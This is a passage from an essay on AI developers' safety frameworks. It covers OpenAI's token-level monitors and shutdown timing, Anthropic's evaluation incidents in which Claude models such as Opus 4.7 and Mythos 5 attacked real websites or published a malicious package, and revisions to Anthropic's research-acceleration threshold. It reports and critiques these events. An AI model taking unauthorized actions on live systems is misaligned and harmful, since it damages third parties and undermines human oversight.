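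The new monitoring has several stages. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. The extra computing power needed varies widely between workloads. OpenAI's rough estimate is 20%, which means a company with a fixed supply can do about 17% less of the monitored work.

OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after monitoring detects a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. The two steps can take up to an hour, which would have been fast enough in July, when three days passed between the agents' return to the internet and their first intrusion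 into Hugging Face's production systems, but faster agents could do serious damage in that time.

Other measures deal with the causes. OpenAI is training its models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. It has also restricted network access and begun placing independent barriers around risky work, so that a single flaw should no longer let a model out.

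OpenAI said its changes were part of a broader tightening of standards and not only a response to Hugging Face. By early December, it had not published the rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that it announced on August 18. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists nine posts from October 7 to November 9, and none of them is a new framework. Most of the existing text dates from 2023, according to Axios.

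OpenAI published a fuller description of its practices on November 18. It divides the safeguards into three stages (research, internal use and release) and covers incident response and disclosure separately. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. Staff can also order a research workload to stop, which should end the model's output within 35 seconds.

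The automatic stop is the bigger improvement. A 35-second shutdown helps little if a person takes an hour to order it, but a model that reaches the internet is now stopped without waiting for that decision. The November account also covers safeguards during development, which the framework had largely left out. However, it does not amend the framework, which still requires those safeguards only at Critical. OpenAI's stated practice is therefore stricter than its published rule until it finishes rewriting the framework.

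### Anthropic's test incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its own cyber tests. On July 30, it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organization, according to the company's breakdown, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog about software and AI. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before Anthropic found it.

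Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Spot checks are a poor way to find events this rare, even when each one would be obvious in the transcript. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in its first search, and the count rose to four incidents.

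The first three incidents occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to find a hidden piece of text in a system set up for it to attack. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the testing partner as Irregular. Anthropic says the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the test environment connected. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Mythos 5 published a malicious software package.

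Part of this was a safeguard failure, since the tests were supposed to be isolated and weren't. The same partner built all four tests, so The Next Web concludes that the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations rather than in four independent model failures. Anthropic now sets requirements that partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

The shared supplier is good evidence that the configuration mattered, but the configuration doesn't fully explain what happened. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so one mistake by another company was enough to expose real systems. Relying on a single safeguard at another company is poor design, even if that safeguard usually works. Anthropic's assumed worst case should have included a test environment that was not isolated.

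On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. This case is clearer because, according to Anthropic, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a broken barrier can't explain its actions.

Anthropic's bounding case was wrong about the cause and about what it excluded. The company's threat model for sabotage leaves out honest mistakes. When a model attacks a real website while its instructions describe a simulation, that is close to an honest mistake, though how close depends on how much evidence the model had that the site was real. The Responsible Scaling Policy also has no threshold for cyberattack, so neither the models' hacking skill nor the lack of safeguards in the tests triggered a requirement under it. The hacking capability was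 not a surprise, since the tests were designed to measure it, and the known harm was far below what Anthropic calls catastrophic.

The disclosures contributed to Anthropic's higher misalignment rating in August, even though that rating concerns sabotage rather than mistakes in a hacking exercise. This seems reasonable, because the incidents were evidence of how well Anthropic could detect unwanted actions, whatever their cause.

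Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The investigators can therefore examine much more than Wijk and colleagues could in six days at OpenAI. They can also ask why nobody noticed the April incident, a question about the company that they couldn't answer from model transcripts alone.

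### The classifiers that were not running

In a different kind of failure, contractors had about 133 million conversations without the biological weapons classifiers over eleven months. That is roughly 400,000 conversations a day in total, and around 2,700 over the whole period for each of the 50,000 or so people with this access.

The assumed worst case already covered this situation, because Anthropic's threshold for known weapons describes people with basic technical training who get help from the model. The document described the harm, the attacker and the required capability, but the safeguards were missing.

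Anthropic partly excluded insiders from its security standard in May 2025, but that exclusion concerned theft of the weights. Even if contractors count as insiders, they could misuse a model by chatting with it, without stealing anything. None of the four parts of the bounding case failed here, and a stricter threshold would not have closed the gap.

The effect of such a gap depends on whether attackers know about it. Suppose a classifier stops 95% of dangerous requests but runs on only 90% of conversations. It stops about 86% of attackers' requests if they are spread evenly across conversations, but none if they all use the uncovered 10%. Most contractors were there to do a job, and very few people want to build a biological weapon, so the actual risk was probably closer to the first case. But Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, and that attacker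 would have faced no classifier.

The logging of suspicious exchanges was also off, so the lack of flagged conversations is weak evidence that nobody asked for dangerous help. A developer with a working classifier can at least estimate how many people are trying to get it from the number of attempts the classifier blocks.

Nuclear plant operators handle this problem by regularly testing their emergency pumps and generators, because equipment that nobody uses can fail without anyone noticing. AI developers could do something similar with little effort. They could write a harmless test request that the classifier should block, send it through every route by which people reach a model, and alert staff whenever the model answers. If Anthropic had run such a test daily on its contractors' accounts, it could have found the gap within a day or so instead of after eleven months.

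## Whether revisions strengthen or weaken the worst case

Developers revise their safety frameworks often. Anthropic has changed its policy eight times since 2023, and OpenAI is still rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Some revision is necessary because a developer that kept its first worst case would still be preparing for the models and attackers of 2023. But developers write the rules they have to follow, so each revision is also a chance to make those rules easier to meet.

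Four questions help in judging a revision:

1. Did new evidence about the threat prompt it, or difficulty in meeting the old rule?
2. Does the new rule cover more than the old one, or less?
3. Did the developer publish its reason before it needed the new rule?
4. Who approved the change, and what did they stand to gain?

A revision can do badly on one of these questions and still be justified. A rule can be hard to meet because it measures the wrong thing, and a narrower rule may leave out only cases that never mattered. The NRC's revision of the design basis threat after September 11 does well on most of these questions. It was a response to attacks, it covered stronger attackers, and the commissioners who approved it didn't operate reactors. It does less well on publication, since the NRC issued its orders in 2003 and didn't propose a public rule until 2005.

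### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

A model that speeds up AI research could shorten the time left to build every other safeguard. Anthropic added a threshold for this danger in October 2024 and has reworded it four times since.

| Version | What crosses the threshold | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025, lower level | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case that the risk from misaligned goals is acceptable |
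| 2.1, March 2025, upper level | A model can dramatically accelerate "effective scaling" | At least ASL-4 security, meant to stop states, and probably a similar written case |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Security research, central logs, behavior tests and risk reports |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with progress measured by what AI can do, not by researchers' productivity | The same |
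| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles its pace because of automation | The same |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) gave separate thresholds to two abilities that had shared one, and required lighter security at the lower threshold. It also treated a model as safely below both thresholds if it couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

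On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that its lower threshold, an automated junior researcher, had become hard to rule out. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that threshold and kept only one for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic cited no evidence that an automated junior researcher had become less dangerous. Its main explanation for the rewrite, the collective-action argument, concerned what one company can promise, not where the threshold belongs. Difficulty with the old rule therefore explains the change better than new evidence about the threat does.

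The effect on coverage was mixed. The written case about misalignment moved to a separate row of the policy, where it could apply sooner. Dropping the lower level changed little for security, because Anthropic's leading models already had ASL-3 security for other reasons. The change to the upper level weakened coverage more. Crossing that level had required at least ASL-4 security, but after the revision Anthropic only recommended comparable security for the whole industry and did not commit to providing it alone.

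### What it means to double the rate of progress

Readers of version 3.0 noticed that "two years of progress in one" could mean twice as much improvement in AI or twice as much output per researcher. In April, Anthropic clarified that the phrase meant twice as much improvement in AI.

The difference is large because AI progress compounds. In the policy's own example, a developer uses three times as much computing power each year and also makes its methods three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold gain in one year and, at the same pace, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 in two. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. If the normal yearly gain is g and progress runs r times as fast, the new yearly gain is

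g^r

If computing power still grows only threefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of ordinary improvement in one year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, roughly estimates how much research labor this would take. Suppose the rate at which methods improve is proportional to √(L × C), where L is labor and C is computing power for experiments. Without extra computing power, multiplying that rate by k takes k² times as much labor. Cotra puts k at about 2 to 3, which implies 4 to 9 times the labor, and perhaps 10 times once researchers have used up the easier ideas.

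Under the reading Anthropic rejected, a tool that doubled researchers' productivity would have crossed the threshold. The same tool would be far below the threshold under the reading Anthropic kept. Anthropic was probably explaining what it had always meant, since "two years of progress" more naturally describes results than effort, but anyone who had relied on the rejected reading now had a much weaker rule.

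The July revision dealt with a subtler case. Suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its old pace because good ideas are running out, but help from AI keeps it steady. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, even though the pace hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this doesn't count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, in which each model speeds up the building of the next. The decision is sound for that purpose, but it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold.

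Under the current wording, the pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Two other phrases make the threshold easier to cross. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" the doubling, and it need only be *plausible* that automation accounts for a substantial part of it.

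Anthropic attributes the July change to questions that came up in discussion and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." That reason is believable, but it isn't evidence about the threat. The timing was unfortunate, because the new wording took effect on July 8 and Anthropic's next risk report judged its models as they stood on July 15.

The same people were responsible for all these changes. The two executives who propose revisions co-founded Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares. The board has to approve their proposals, but nobody outside Anthropic's governance does.

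### The factor of 1.97

In the public version of that risk report, from August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

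METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. In Anthropic's example, that would turn a ninefold yearly gain into about a 76-fold one, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. No one can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. "Less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but it suggested a margin that Anthropic's own figures didn't show. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

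In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean toward thinking the models had not crossed it. The two organizations therefore disagreed less about whether the models had crossed the threshold by July than about how plainly Anthropic should have said that the judgment was close.

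Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, concluded in November that the threshold "has already been crossed." That judgment rests on later evidence, which METR collected from August 12 to October 29 with access to Anthropic's internal measurements and staff. Most of METR's team thought Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. If the earlier pace produced a ninefold gain over some period, that range would produce a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold over the same length of time.

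The public part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR also judged that AI probably accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, but that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

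Even a true doubling on METR's measure might not meet the policy's definition. The policy compares the current pace with the *fastest* sustained progress before AI contributed much. METR's baseline includes a stretch when Anthropic was improving relatively slowly, which makes any later speedup look bigger.

The word "expect" supports the opposite conclusion. A company that estimates its acceleration at just under two, and whose next models are likely to speed up research further, has good reason to expect a doubling soon. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how far ahead the expectation can extend. Whether the line had been crossed in July may depend more on that unspecified period than on the small difference between 1.97 and 2.

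Outsiders can't go much further than this. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That worry is legitimate when the danger is faster AI development, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't tell which mattered more for any particular redaction.

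### Crossing the threshold on a forecast

Anthropic announced in the paperwork for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared the three versions of that paperwork. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

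The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that Anthropic doesn't think that model has met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain. This is compatible with the other statement, which is about the direction of Anthropic's research rather than a single model.

Using a forecast is sensible here because benchmark results arrive only after the research behind them is finished, and a company that waits for them will always decide late. Published estimates had also been rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces them from at least 1.5 in a system card about six weeks earlier, to 1.7 in another, to 1.9 in METR's assessment.

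But nobody outside Anthropic can check the forecast. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. It also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

The practical consequences are also unclear. Several of Anthropic's promises apply only to "highly capable" models, those past this threshold. If only future models are expected to cross it, Anthropic could argue that none of its existing models is highly capable, and that its duty to have an outsider review a heavily redacted risk report hasn't begun. Its promise to delay development while it is clearly ahead of its competitors, however, also covers a model it will "imminently develop." In the filing, the company said it was still evaluating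 the implications.

### Three more changes

Anthropic used to tie each capability threshold to an AI Safety Level, a set of required protections such as ASL-3. It gave up this system in stages. In October 2024 it replaced many of ASL-3's detailed controls with the outcomes they should achieve. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for the next level by the time its models reached the current one. In version 3.0 of its framework, it stopped fixing protections for future levels and instead described the argument a developer should be able to make. "AI Safety Level" now refers only to protections already in place.

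Anthropic's reason is that a list of controls drawn up in advance is "overly rigid." The difficulty was real, since in March 2025 the company still hadn't specified what ASL-4 would involve. An argument can also cover an attacker that the list left out. But an argument is harder to enforce, because an inspector can see that a control is missing, while reasonable people may disagree about whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges this and says the best solution would be for third parties to judge the arguments. The NRC is proposing a similar change that would let plants replace some fixed security rules with proof that an attack would not release too much radiation. Unlike plant owners, who have to satisfy the NRC, Anthropic's executives decide for themselves whether the company's arguments are strong enough.

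In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities its framework tracks. It had rated GPT-4o at Medium for persuasion in 2024, and under the old framework Medium was the highest rating at which it could release a model. OpenAI said at the time that it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, guidelines for model behavior and investigations of influence operations. The change narrowed the framework, but it also follows from OpenAI's new test that severe harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, since the harm from propaganda rarely is.

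That September, Google DeepMind instead added a critical level for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. Anthropic had left persuasion out in March because it considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood."

The three companies had access to much the same public research and reached different answers within six months, so their differences probably didn't come from evidence about the threat. OpenAI's definition of severe harm explains its choice better. Google probably made its addition partly because the EU's code of practice, which it had signed that summer, requires developers to assess harmful manipulation.

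### Learning or loosening

Some changes followed criticism, which gives some support to the argument that frameworks improve with use. Readers found the ambiguity in version 3.0, and Anthropic fixed it within six weeks. In May 2026, METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report. By August, Anthropic was publishing an estimate of the acceleration and had given METR the private figures behind it.

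The risk reports that came with version 3.0 are also better than some critics had expected. The newsletter thezvi first expressed skepticism about them but later called the August report "very cool" because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things that it didn't have to. Anthropic also declared its own threshold met before any model had reached it, which a company determined to avoid that threshold would be unlikely to do.

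The argument that bounds loosen as models approach them rests mainly on the timing of Anthropic's revisions. Anthropic dropped the lower research level two weeks after admitting it could barely rule that level out. It excluded most insiders from its security standard eight days before the standard first applied, and it gave up its numerical buffer when it found it couldn't establish one. thezvi argued that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

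Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its threshold for novel weapons bears on both readings, because it tightened one part and relaxed another. It tightened the threshold by lowering the required harm to the scale of COVID-19, and relaxed it by raising the required ability. In February, a model had only to "significantly help" attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, but now it has to replace a world-leading specialist. In June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so the model may well have met February's ability requirement. It is unclear whether it would also have met February's higher harm requirement. A company that wanted only to keep its models below the threshold would not have lowered the required harm, but Anthropic raised the required ability when its newest model was about to meet the old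 requirement.

Learning explains most of the changes in definitions well. Anthropic's threshold for AI research measures something more specific than it did in 2025, and its wording now covers cases that nobody had considered then. Learning doesn't explain the changes in consequences nearly as well. In March 2025, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have required security against states. When Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026, this triggered no particular level of security. In between, the company published nothing to suggest that states had become less interested in stealing such a model, but its view of what it could achieve alone had changed.

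The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, explains that one goal of these policies was to create "forcing functions." If a company had publicly declared that it was unsafe to train a certain kind of model without certain protections, its staff would hurry to build those protections. A threshold with no fixed requirement can still serve as a warning, but it puts much less pressure on staff to prepare. Anthropic's published roadmap of safety goals is supposed to create that pressure instead. The goals are not binding, although the company says it will try not to weaken them merely because it can't meet them.

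### Which engineering habits AI developers have adopted

Like the NRC, AI developers write the bound down, and in one respect they do it better. Anthropic publishes every version of its policy with a changelog, and most revisions with a marked-up comparison, whereas the NRC can change the number of attackers in a secret document. Developers also have something like a duty to reconsider the bound. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and Meta has promised to review its framework yearly. Paid jailbreakers and automated attackers test AI safeguards much as mock assaults test the defenses of nuclear plants.

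Outside review is only partly in place. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their work for METR. It did neither, and they didn't change any conclusions. METR had better terms for the November assessment, including the right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted material. But METR still needs an invitation, whereas GAO could audit the NRC because Congress wanted it to. Inside Anthropic, scrutiny of the most sensitive material has narrowed. Since July, the company has had to show fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

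No developer has an equivalent of the NRC's commissioners, who set the worst case that nuclear plants must be designed against but don't profit from the plants. When a framework excludes a threat, the developer usually handles it under another internal policy, as OpenAI does with persuasion, or leaves it to governments that haven't agreed to take it on.

Developers also don't have to consult anyone before they change a rule. The NRC published a draft of its 2007 rule sixteen months in advance and had to answer the public's comments. Under its policy, Anthropic can publish a revision on the day it takes effect, so outsiders may find problems only after the new wording is in force, as they did with version 3.0. With even a month's notice of the July wording, METR and others could have asked how far ahead Anthropic could "expect" a doubling, before the company had to apply the word to its own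 models.
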